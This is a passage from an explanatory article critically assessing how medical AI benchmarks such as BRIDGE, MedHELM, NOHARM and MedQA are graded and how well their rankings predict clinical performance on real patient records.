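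ROUGE is the furthest from medical judgement. BRIDGE averages three versions, which count the single words an answer shares with the reference, the pairs of neighbouring words they share, and the words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both. Suppose the reference summary is "The patient had a heart attack and received a stent". The table shows two possible answers, each also ten words long.

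| Answer | Medically right? | Average ROUGE, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Doctors treated her NSTEMI by opening the narrowed coronary artery" | Yes | 7 |
| "The patient had a panic attack and received a sedative" | No | 76 |

The accurate answer shares only the word "the" with the reference. Real summaries are longer, so the contrast is rarely this extreme, but a good summary in a doctor's own words would also score far below 100. Models typically score about 20 on BRIDGE's writing tasks. If a benchmark were split equally among label, extraction and writing tasks, a model that scored 67, 45 and 20 on them would score 44 overall.

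The mix of tasks also affects comparisons between specialties. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.5 on BRIDGE's neurology tasks, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, another leading model, scored 22.5 on oncology. Several of the oncology tasks require finding tumour terms in Spanish text and assigning codes to them, which is hard in any specialty, so the gap is not good evidence that models understand cancer less well than strokes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging different metrics makes the overall score inconsistent, and their leaderboard also reports each type of task separately.

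### What five examples changed

BRIDGE's scoring programs require answers in a fixed format. If a model breaks the format on a labelling task, the program replaces its answer with a random label. On extraction and writing tasks, it counts the answer as empty. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format can therefore score zero on an extraction or writing task and get half marks by chance on a labelling task.

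Wu and colleagues tested every model with instructions alone, and again with five solved examples of the task. With the examples, 91 of the 95 models scored higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study, and the medical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1.

A model can't learn much medicine from five randomly chosen examples, but it can learn which labels to use, how long an answer should be and what the annotators counted as a finding. So a good part of the gap between 43.8 and 100 probably reflects conventions that the instructions didn't make clear. The agents tested on M4Bench likewise scored higher once they had guidance on the answer key's conventions. Some conventions have medical content, such as the threshold between a mild and a severe case, so format doesn't account for all of the 11.7 points.

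Asking the models to reason step by step before answering mostly lowered their scores, and only 11 improved slightly. This would be surprising if clinical reasoning were the main difficulty. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models lack the medical knowledge to reason accurately over several steps, but longer answers may also make format errors more likely.

Wu and colleagues did not test doctors on BRIDGE, so there is no human score to compare with 44.8. They say that judging a model's safety on any particular task would require such a comparison. They also used the labels that came with each dataset, including the errors. A doctor who took BRIDGE without examples might score 50 or 80, and the 47-point gap between the two published figures would mean something quite different in each case.

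BRIDGE is better suited to comparing models, because they all face the same tasks and scoring. One result is hard to explain by format. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical version of a general model, scored 20.2, while the general model scored 29.0. If the medical model had only misunderstood what the tasks required, giving both models five examples should have narrowed the gap. The gap grew from 8.8 points to 12.5, with the medical model scoring 31.0 and the general one 43.5. Wu and colleagues point out that developers often train medical models on a narrow set of tasks, and that Meditron's developers trained and tested it only on multiple-choice questions. This fits the experiment by Alaa and colleagues, in which the medical models did worse than Llama 3 on hospital notes.

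None of these scores comes from the best models of late 2026, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025. Wu and colleagues keep adding models to their public leaderboard, which had 107 in June 2026, according to Mass General Brigham.

### The same kind of writing, scored 20 or 80

Stanford's MedHELM collection has grown from 31 datasets to 37 benchmarks. Thirteen of them are new, and 12 of those use health records. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Most free-text answers have no single correct wording, so they had a "jury" of three language models rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

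| Category | Benchmarks | Of which graded by the jury | Range of the nine models' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that models do well at writing because they are strong in language, while structured tasks need specialised knowledge and logic, and administrative tasks may use data unlike anything in training. They may be right, but the grading could produce the same pattern. The two highest-scoring categories are the only two in which the jury grades most of the benchmarks. It grades none of the administrative benchmarks, where an answer usually has to match the reference exactly.

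Comparing BRIDGE with MedHELM suggests that scores depend heavily on the grading method. Both benchmarks have models write parts of discharge summaries, and both were used to test DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writing tasks typically score about 20 out of 100 under BRIDGE's ROUGE grading and about 80 from MedHELM's jury. The tasks aren't identical, but their differences are unlikely to account for a 60-point gap. A reader comparing MedQA scores with scores on clinical writing could therefore conclude that models do very badly on clinical text or rather well, depending on which benchmark the writing scores came from.

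The jury's average ratings for clarity were between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5, which is unsurprising because all these models write fluently. Its average ratings for completeness were only 3.4 to 3.8. Averaging the three criteria therefore gives every model nearly full marks for a third of its score, and a note with important omissions can still score well. For a discharge summary, the completeness rating alone would be more informative.

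### Who decides whether a note is good?

To check the jury, Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 of the models' answers by the same three criteria. Of these answers, 31 were clinical notes and 25 were replies to patients' questions. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

| Comparison | Agreement |
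| --- | --- |
| Jury and clinicians | 0.47 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning to a reference answer) and clinicians | 0.44 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) and clinicians | 0.36 |

The 0.43 is the most important figure because it means that clinicians often disagreed about the quality of the same note. An automatic grader therefore can't come close to perfect agreement with them. For free text, a benchmark's "correct" score depends partly on which clinicians its makers ask.

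Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury's ratings agree with clinicians' ratings more closely than clinicians' ratings agree with one another. On these figures, BERTScore also exceeds the agreement among clinicians, by 0.01, but few people would let it replace a doctor's judgement. An average of three ratings also has less random noise than one person's rating, so a jury can agree with clinicians slightly more than they agree with one another without being a better judge of medicine.

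Fifty-six answers are too few to rank the graders. If we treat the 0.47 as an ordinary correlation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.65, which includes all the other figures in the table. The study also covered only two of the 13 benchmarks the jury grades, as the researchers acknowledge.

Weak agreement on single answers matters less when comparing models, because random errors tend to average out. If a grader's random error on one answer is typically 1 point, its error on the average of 400 answers is about 0.05. But if a grader adds 0.2 points to every long answer, a model that always writes long answers will still gain 0.2 points on average. Bedi and colleagues tried seven different juries, and on 12 of the 13 benchmarks all seven ranked the same models best and worst. This makes it unlikely that one unusual judge determined the results, but it can't rule out a bias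 shared by language models, because all the judges were language models.

### Ranks and percentiles

MedHELM's main ranking avoids BRIDGE's problem of averaging unlike scores by using win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Each comparison is within one benchmark, so the ranking never adds a wording score to an accuracy score. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini led with 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%.

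Win rate does not account for the size of each win, however. The models' average scores differed much less than their win rates, ranging from 0.68 to 0.77. The two measures also rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differently. GPT-4o had a slightly higher average score (0.74 against 0.73) but a lower win rate (58% against 63%).

Bedi and colleagues compared these ranks with general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile to the 44th and GPT-4o from the 80th to the 56th, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed near the top. They take this as proof that general benchmarks can't reliably predict performance on medical tasks.

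The percentiles may exaggerate these falls. GPT-4o came fifth of nine models on MedHELM and Gemini 2.0 Flash came sixth, which puts them at the 56th and 44th percentiles. No position among nine models corresponds to the 80th or 86th percentile, so the general percentiles must come from a different set of models. If the nine were the top nine in a general ranking of 45, the fifth would be at the 91st percentile there and at the 56th among the nine, even though the order was the same. The difference in order between the two models is a firmer finding, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had the higher general percentile but GPT-4o did better on MedHELM.

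### The same question with more of the record

*ObGynLongBench* can show how much harder a question becomes when the model is given more of the patient's record. Each question concerns a decision at a particular point in a pregnancy and has four answer options. The model answers it three times, once with only the relevant evidence, once with everything recorded that day, and once with the patient's full history up to that point.

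The full history contains, on average, 479 laboratory results, 82 measurements such as blood pressure, 25 notes and 6 ultrasound reports. For a question about a liver condition of pregnancy, the relevant evidence might be an itch, a bile acid result and the week of pregnancy, each in a different part of the record.

The researchers tested 17 models, and the table shows the percentage of questions that six of them answered correctly.

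| Model | Relevant evidence only | Same-day record | Full history | Drop from evidence to full history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 12.5 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 7.6 |

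Every model did worse with the full history, by 14.5 points on average. Answer format, guessing and the choice of metric can't explain the drop, because none of them changed. Wrong reference answers are also an unlikely explanation, since the resident doctors who checked a sample had the full histories and accepted nearly all the answers.

The design also shows that adding the full record accounts for only part of the difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash got 20.9% of questions wrong with only the relevant evidence and 31.3% wrong with the full record, so about two thirds of its error rate was there before the rest of the record was added. If the researchers had instead compared its 68.7% accuracy on the full record with a score of 99% on MedQA, they would have attributed a gap of 30 points to the record, when its measured effect is about 10.

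Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same-day record alone, presumably because the day's entries often lack something important. The three exceptions were all medical models. The researchers attribute this to short context windows (limits on how much text a model can take in at once), and say that models with windows under 256,000 tokens (fragments of text) did worse with the full history. Their results don't fully support this, because Phi-4-mini and Gemma-4-E4B have windows of about 131,000 tokens and both did better with the full history.

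Accuracy also varied with where the evidence was. With the full history, the 17 models averaged about 61% on questions that needed one visible fact, 59% on those that combined several facts from around the same time, and 54% on those that needed facts from much earlier. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the questions differ, and decisions that depend on a patient's whole pregnancy may also be medically harder.

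The size of the drop depends partly on how a model reads the record. The researchers tried several methods with three Qwen3.5 models, which averaged 75.1% when given only the evidence and 59.6% when they read the full history at once. Letting the models search the record step by step raised the average from 59.6% to 64.2%, recovering about 30% of the loss. Two other methods scored below 59.6%. The models averaged 52.7% when they read the record as page images and 57.9% when they summarised it week by week. A hospital that tests a model by pasting in the whole file may therefore underestimate how well it could do with a search tool.

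The 14.5-point gap may overstate the difference between an exam question and a record, because an exam vignette usually includes some irrelevant details, while the evidence-only version contains just the facts that support the answer. On a vignette of the same case with a few distracting findings, a model would probably score between the two.

All the patients came from one Chinese hospital, and the commercial models were the smaller, faster versions that companies sell. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in the open models because it often made the text too long for them to process. The scores of larger models with reasoning switched on might drop less. The design would work in any specialty. A cardiology version could use Mrs Novak's ECG and two troponin results as the evidence, and everything in her file up to the second result as the history.

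## Do the models that lead on benchmarks also lead on clinical cases?

A hospital choosing between models needs a benchmark that ranks them correctly. Alaa and colleagues tested too few models to show whether MedQA does. Two larger studies of language models offer better evidence, and a third study examines how consistently simpler prediction algorithms rank across hospital databases.

### A correlation of 0.59

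Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, used published results instead of running their own tests. They searched for studies from January 2023 to January 2025 that compared at least three language models on a medical task, and generally took one score per model and task. This gave them 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks, from 168 studies. They then looked up the models' scores on nine medical and six general benchmarks.

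For each task, the study compared how the models ranked on the task with how they ranked on each benchmark. It then averaged each benchmark's correlations across tasks, giving larger evaluations more weight. MedQA had the highest average Spearman's ρ, at 0.59.

The average task had only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so an average of 0.59 is hard to interpret. Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. MedQA's average τ was 0.52, which means that MedQA and the clinical task ranked about 76% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

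The table breaks the result down by type of task, with the last column calculated from τ.

| Type of task | Tasks | Average ρ with MedQA | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

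MedQA scores predicted performance well on tasks that resemble MedQA's questions, but poorly on information extraction. BRIDGE's results suggest that this is because extraction scores depend heavily on whether a model knows the annotators' conventions. The weaker link for patients' questions is less certain because, with seven tasks and three or four models in each, chance alone could move the average by about 0.4 in either direction.

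Kim and Yoon consider 0.59 low because medical benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.79 on average. But they calculated each correlation between benchmarks from at least 49 models, which ranged from very weak to very strong. Three or four models in one study usually cover a narrower range, which lowers the correlation.

### What counted as clinical

Kim and Yoon describe the tasks as "real-world clinical settings", but few seem to have involved a patient's file. Of the 702 evaluations, 38.6% used clinical vignettes, 22.8% used quizzes from textbooks, medical societies and educational websites, and 16.2% used specialists' board exams. Two thirds were multiple-choice. The vignettes include cases based on real patients, published case reports and patients invented by language models, and the paper doesn't give separate results for these three types.

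Part of the 0.59 average therefore reflects MedQA's correlation with other exams. MedQA's average ρ was 0.76 with board exams and 0.66 with quizzes, but 0.58 with common patient questions, 0.54 with vignettes and 0.36 with other sources. Without the exams and quizzes, the average weighted by number of tasks is about 0.50. These correlations cover 94 of the 195 tasks.

General benchmarks correlated with the clinical tasks almost as strongly as MedQA did. GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, had an average correlation of 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, had 0.52. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, MedQA has convergent evidence here but very little discriminant evidence. It seems to predict mostly general ability, which a maths test measures nearly as well.

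Kim and Yoon could not find 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores they needed, so they estimated them statistically from each model's other scores. They had MedQA scores for 129 of the 138 models in their benchmark data. Most of the missing scores were for six medical subsets of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, where fewer than half of the models had scores. The correlation of 0.59 therefore depends little on the estimates, but the finding that MedQA predicts better than the other medical benchmarks depends on them a lot.

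Kim and Yoon sometimes had to guess which model a study had used. When a paper listed the model only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4", they assumed it was the newest version available a few months before the paper's submission or publication. GPT models account for 51.7% of the evaluations, so much of the correlation may come from GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5 on both benchmarks and clinical cases.

They also estimated each model's overall clinical ability and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o match or exceed doctors. These estimates look unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B was the only open model to pass their threshold for human-level performance, while the far larger Llama 3 70B did not. The calculation adjusted for the type of task but not for the difficulty of each task, so a model gets a higher estimate if it was tested in studies with easy questions.

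The study supports the limited conclusion that, among models from 2023 and 2024, those with higher MedQA scores usually did better in other published medical tests too. It can't show whether this holds for real records, because it doesn't separate them from the other material.

### NOHARM's consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses cases that are closer to practice. They come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist answers it using the patient's file.

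The researchers began with 16,399 consultations and kept 4,356 recent ones that had a specialist's reply. Three physicians sampled these and chose 149 cases with enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists then reviewed the 149 cases and excluded any that even one reviewer rejected. The final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with added or changed details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items.

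To protect patients, the physicians changed exact ages, laboratory values and other details that didn't matter to the question. In 61% of cases, the researchers also made small changes to the recommendations or added missing information. The cases are therefore somewhat tidier than the originals, and the mix depends on which ones the physicians chose. They also come from outpatients with puzzling but rarely urgent problems, so they would not include a night in the emergency department like Mrs Novak's.

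Suppose a woman had a heart attack three months ago and now has a stent. Her muscles have ached since she started taking a statin, so her family doctor writes to a cardiologist. A model has to say, in its own words, what the doctor should do. Sensible actions include a blood test for muscle damage and perhaps a different statin. Stopping the drugs that keep her stent from clotting would be dangerous.

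For each real case, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions, 17,278 in all. They merged similar proposals into 4,249 actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means leaving the action out could harm the patient, and a rating of 3 or less means taking it could harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it as severe.

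The main score is a version of F1 that gives serious errors more weight, and a response with any severe error gets zero for that case. Language models grade the responses. They agreed with physicians on whether a response contained a given action, with a kappa of 0.80, slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another.

This method can underrate doctors relative to models. Every action on the list came from one of eight language models, so a doctor gets no credit for a good idea that none of them proposed. Models related to those eight may also have a small advantage over other models.

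### Severe harm by model

PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* gives results from the first version of the paper, from December 2025.

| Model | Severe errors per 100 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0, a clinical tool | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |

The order of these four models could easily be due to chance, including the surprising lead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model, over GPT-5. With 100 cases, a rate of about 13% has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points.

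By mid-2026, Wu and colleagues had changed the scoring and tested newer models. Their results covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. These made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences between them. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test.

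The clinical tools' lead over general-purpose models on NOHARM may be an example of a ranking that differs between exams and cases. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues, whose title reports that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. The two teams may have tested different tools or versions, so this is only a hint.

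Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians did better with access to AI than without it, but scored below the leading models working alone. The rubric's origins may explain part of that difference.

Some of the NOHARM cases are public and others are private. Models' scores on the two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, so the models probably hadn't memorised the public cases. To check that memorisation would show up, the researchers gave two models the public answers, one through its prompt and the other through further training. Both became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. The high correlation also means NOHARM ranks models consistently across different cases, at least when the models vary widely in ability. If another benchmark poorly predicts NOHARM scores, noise in NOHARM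 is unlikely to be the main reason.

### "Tracked" or "decoupled"?

The paper's conclusion about other benchmarks has changed from version to version. The first two versions report correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between safety and other benchmarks across 31 models. Those benchmarks are apparently GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Neither is a medical exam, so the correlations don't show how well MedQA predicts safety.

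According to PPC Land, the first version also found that reasoning ability and larger size predicted only "restraint", roughly a model's tendency to avoid unwarranted actions, and not safety or completeness. This makes sense if most severe errors are omissions, because a model that makes fewer unnecessary suggestions can still omit a vital one.

The abstract of the June 2026 version says that safety "tracked" general and medical benchmarks but "decoupled at the frontier", meaning among the best models. Wu and colleagues compared NOHARM with six benchmarks, including LMArena, first for all models and then for the top half on each benchmark. They report R², the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts. The table also gives the square root of R², which is the correlation without its sign.

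| Comparison | R² | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two versions, 31 models | 0.37–0.41 | 0.61–0.64 |
| June 2026, all models, overall score | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| June 2026, all models, severe errors | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| June 2026, top half, overall score | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| June 2026, top half, severe errors | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The June figures are medians across the six benchmarks. Across all models, the link was clearly stronger in June than before. The numbers look similar because the June figure, 0.62, is an R², while the earlier figures, 0.61 to 0.64, are correlations.

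Several changes could explain this. The researchers added models, including older ones, and a wider range of ability raises a correlation. They also replaced the original safety score and compared NOHARM with more benchmarks. The papers don't separate these effects. Rescoring the original 31 models under the new rules would show how much the choice of models mattered.

"Decoupled" overstates the drop among the best models. Keeping only the top half of any group reduces the spread of scores, which alone lowers R². If benchmark scores follow a bell curve, the top half has about 60% of the full group's standard deviation. A benchmark equally informative about strong and weak models would then have an R² of about 0.37 with the overall score, down from 0.62, and about 0.29 with severe errors, down from 0.53. So the narrower range accounts for more than half of each drop.

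The rest of the drop may be real or due to chance. If the top half contains about 20 models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.74, which includes the 0.61 expected from the narrower range alone. If scores bunch up near a benchmark's maximum, the spread among the top models would also be smaller than a bell curve implies.

It matters more to researchers than to hospitals whether the benchmarks have stopped measuring anything relevant or the leading models are just too similar. In either case, hospitals can learn little from the scores about which leading model is safest.

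The July 2026 abstract no longer mentions the correlations, but says that AI tools can give advice with the potential for severe harm "despite strong performance on medical knowledge benchmarks". This claim is about how well the tools perform, not how they rank against each other. The introduction still says it is unclear whether gains in knowledge are a proxy for safe management.

No version's abstract reports a correlation with MedQA, but the June version plots the best MedQA and NOHARM scores over time, using 39 models for each. MedQA scores quickly approached their maximum, while NOHARM scores improved only modestly. The best models can therefore still differ on NOHARM when their MedQA scores are all close to the maximum.

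### Rankings across hospital databases

Rankings can be much more stable when the tests are similar. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) compared 12 algorithms that make yes-or-no predictions from structured health record data. These algorithms are not chatbots, and the study involved no exam scores.

They used MIMIC-IV and NWICU, a collection of intensive care records from Northwestern. For each database, they had ten clinically meaningful tasks, such as predicting death or organ failure, and ten random tasks, which involved predicting whether a randomly chosen code would appear in the patient's record within a randomly chosen period. They trained every algorithm on each task and ranked the algorithms by average AUROC for each of the four combinations of database and task type.

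Between any two settings, 76 to 92% of pairs of algorithms ranked in the same order, or about 50 to 61 of the 66 possible pairs among 12 algorithms. On MIMIC-IV, 91% of pairs ranked in the same order on the random and meaningful tasks. The same algorithm came first and the same three came last in all four settings, while those in the middle changed places more often.

Random tasks have almost nothing to do with clinical judgement, yet they ranked the algorithms in nearly the same order as the meaningful tasks did. A test can evidently rank systems well without resembling the work it is meant to predict, as with Cronbach and Meehl's block test for workers.

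Pollet and McDermott's findings don't establish that MedQA ranks language models well. They retrained every algorithm for each database and task, so they compared methods of building a model, whereas a hospital that buys a language model usually gets a finished product. They also gave the algorithms the same kind of data and scored them the same way throughout, but moving from an exam to a patient's notes can change the text, the form of the answer and the scoring all at once.

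The agreement between the rankings may also be slightly overestimated. Pollet and McDermott had AI coding agents rebuild all 12 algorithms from their original descriptions and code. They tested the rebuilt algorithms, but if an agent built one badly, it would do poorly in every setting and make the rankings look more consistent.

Single tasks ranked algorithms less reliably than averages did. On a typical clinical task, about 15 to 17% of pairs of algorithms ranked in the opposite order from their averages in that setting, compared with 8 to 11% on random tasks. The algorithm that is best on average may therefore not be best at the one prediction a hospital needs. The researchers say that clinically meaningful tasks remain essential when choosing a system for actual use.

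### What is known about the leading models?

Together, the studies of language models suggest that benchmarks mainly separate weak models from strong ones. This can still produce a moderate overall correlation, because a group with both weak and strong models contains many easy comparisons. MedQA ordered 76% of pairs correctly in Kim and Yoon's data, but many of those pairs probably compared models from different generations. NOHARM shows the pattern more directly, with a strong correlation across all models and a much weaker one among the top half.

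Neither result comes from a direct comparison of MedQA with real records. Kim and Yoon mostly compared MedQA with exams, quizzes and vignettes. Wu and colleagues used cases based on real patients, but they seem to have compared them mostly with general benchmarks. In their matching experiment, Alaa and colleagues used both MedQA and hospital notes, but tested only seven models. MedHELM's changes in rank aren't a direct comparison either, because the percentiles came from different sets of models.

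When two models' MedQA scores are far apart, such as 60% and 95%, there is still good reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on most clinical tasks, though extracting information from notes may be an exception.

There is the least evidence for the newest models. Kim and Yoon's literature search ended in January 2025, before most of today's reasoning models came out. NOHARM includes newer models. Doximity's *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among those tested. Doximity sells one of the clinical tools that did well, but there is little reason to doubt its list of models.

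*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark made by the company Cortico, includes still newer models. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol with 69.2, GPT-6 Astra with 68.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 68.5. Cortico could not reliably separate Claude Opus 5.5 from the next four. Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. Of the 190 pairs of models, 140 differed clearly, and 86 did so by a stricter standard.

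Cortico doesn't compare these scores with exam results, so we can't tell from the scores whether MedQA's ranking holds for the newest models. The leading models seem hard to rank even on a test designed to measure safety directly, which leaves no clear order for an exam to predict.

The leading models may still differ in ways that matter. If one model makes a severe error in 3% of cases and another in 4%, a hospital that used the second for 10,000 consultations could expect about 100 additional severe errors. But if the two models' errors are unrelated, detecting that difference reliably would take about 5,300 cases. NOHARM has 100 core cases, and its variants add little independent evidence about how often a model makes errors on new patients.

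## How far can a test on past records support claims about use in care?

Even if researchers collected 5,300 cases and could reliably tell which of two leading models makes fewer severe errors, they would know only how the models respond to the records of patients whose treatment is over. A hospital wants to know what will happen to its next patients if doctors use the model, and researchers can't determine that from past records alone.

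### What a past record leaves out

A record contains only the outcomes of what the doctors actually did. At midnight, Mrs Novak's doctor waited for the second troponin result. If a model given the same file had advised imaging her heart's arteries immediately, her record could not show how that would have turned out.

Past records contain no outcomes for a model's advice when it differs from the doctors' treatment, which is where the model might be most useful. Suppose a model agrees with the doctors' treatment in 80 of 100 past cases, and 72 of those patients recovered well. In the other 20 cases, the model would have chosen a different treatment, and 12 of the patients recovered well under the doctors' treatment. The doctors' total is therefore 84. The model's total could have been anything from 72 to 92, because anywhere from none to all of those 20 patients might have recovered well under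 its advice.

Researchers can narrow the range of possible outcomes under the treatment a model prefers by finding similar patients who received it. This works only if the record contains whatever led doctors to treat those patients differently. For example, if doctors treat patients who look grey and sweaty sooner but don't record how they looked, those patients may do worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Diagnoses are easier to check because a model's advice doesn't change which illness the patient already had, although doctors only confirm illnesses in patients they test.

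Past records also don't show how clinicians would respond to a model's advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, cites a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through six written cases. Doctors without AI scored 74% and those with GPT-4 scored 76%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In NOHARM's randomised study, physicians with AI also scored below the leading models working alone.

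A model tested on past records also cannot question the real patient. The same comment describes a simulated emergency department that Ferber and colleagues built from 574 MIMIC-IV cases, in which AI agents diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly and doctors 78.1%. The simulated patients' replies came from the text of discharge summaries. If nobody had asked the real patient a question, or nobody had written down the answer, the simulation had no true answer to draw on.

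### From old records to a trial

Researchers can fill these gaps in steps, each of which costs more than the last.

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past records | The model reads the files of earlier patients | How often its answers match what doctors later established | Whether it copes with records as they arrive, and what its advice would change |
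| Silent running | The model reads current records, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers | Whether its accuracy holds up on new patients and unfinished files | How clinicians and patients would respond |
| Supervised use | Clinicians or patients use the model while a doctor can step in | Whether people can work with it, and which common errors occur | Whether care is better than it would have been without the model |
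| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with the model | Whether the model changes care or outcomes in that setting | Other settings, later models and rare harms |

Running a model silently on current cases avoids two risks of testing it on past records. Nobody can accidentally give the model a later result, because that result doesn't exist yet, and the model can't have seen the case in training. But the model's advice still doesn't affect care, so the disputed cases remain unresolved.

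A randomised trial compares patients whose clinicians had a model with patients whose clinicians did not. If the groups are alike at the start, the second group shows what would have happened to the first without the model. Researchers still have to choose an outcome to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that are easy to attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death, which have many other causes. In Mrs Novak's case, it would be fairly easy to tell whether a model had prompted the second troponin test, but her survival a year later would depend on many other things.

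### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two experienced doctors on 76 real cases from a Boston hospital in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in Science. They chose patients at random from those who came to the emergency department during two weeks and went on to a general medical ward or intensive care. This excluded patients who went home and those who, like Mrs Novak, went to cardiology. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail.

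At each of three stages, the models and the doctors read the same text from the record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | What the record provided | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
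| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports, the doctor's reasoning | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission | The admission note, including its assessment and plan | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

Two other doctors established each final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and then graded the lists without being told who had written them. To hide the source, software spelled out abbreviations and put every list into the same format. The blinding worked for most lists but not all. When asked who had written each list, one reviewer answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of them and the other for 94.4%. The first reviewer identified the source correctly for 15.2%, so that reviewer's guesses were nearly always right. Grading also required judgement, and the two reviewers initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

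o1 was ahead of the better physician by 9 of 76 cases at triage, but by only 2 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, the third. One likely reason is that the admission note contains the admitting doctor's own assessment, which may name the diagnosis. The comparison is still fair because everyone read the same note, but o1's score of 81.6% at admission shows little about how well it diagnoses unaided. The triage result is better evidence of that, although the nurse had already entered a presumptive diagnosis by then.

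The study supports the claim that o1 listed the right illness more often than two internal medicine specialists when all three read the same sparse notes on patients whom one hospital later admitted. It doesn't show that o1 outperforms emergency doctors, because the two physicians were not emergency specialists and never saw the patients. Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and point out that emergency decisions are often more about who needs care first, who can go home and what to do immediately than about naming the illness. They used the word "superhuman" in the preprint's title but not in the published one.

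### Discharge summaries in London

Descriptions of a study can make it sound closer to live use than it was. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes testing AI "in a real clinical setting". Twelve doctors judged summaries of 1,294 hospital stays, about half of them written by GPT-4o mini and half by clinicians. They would have signed off 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

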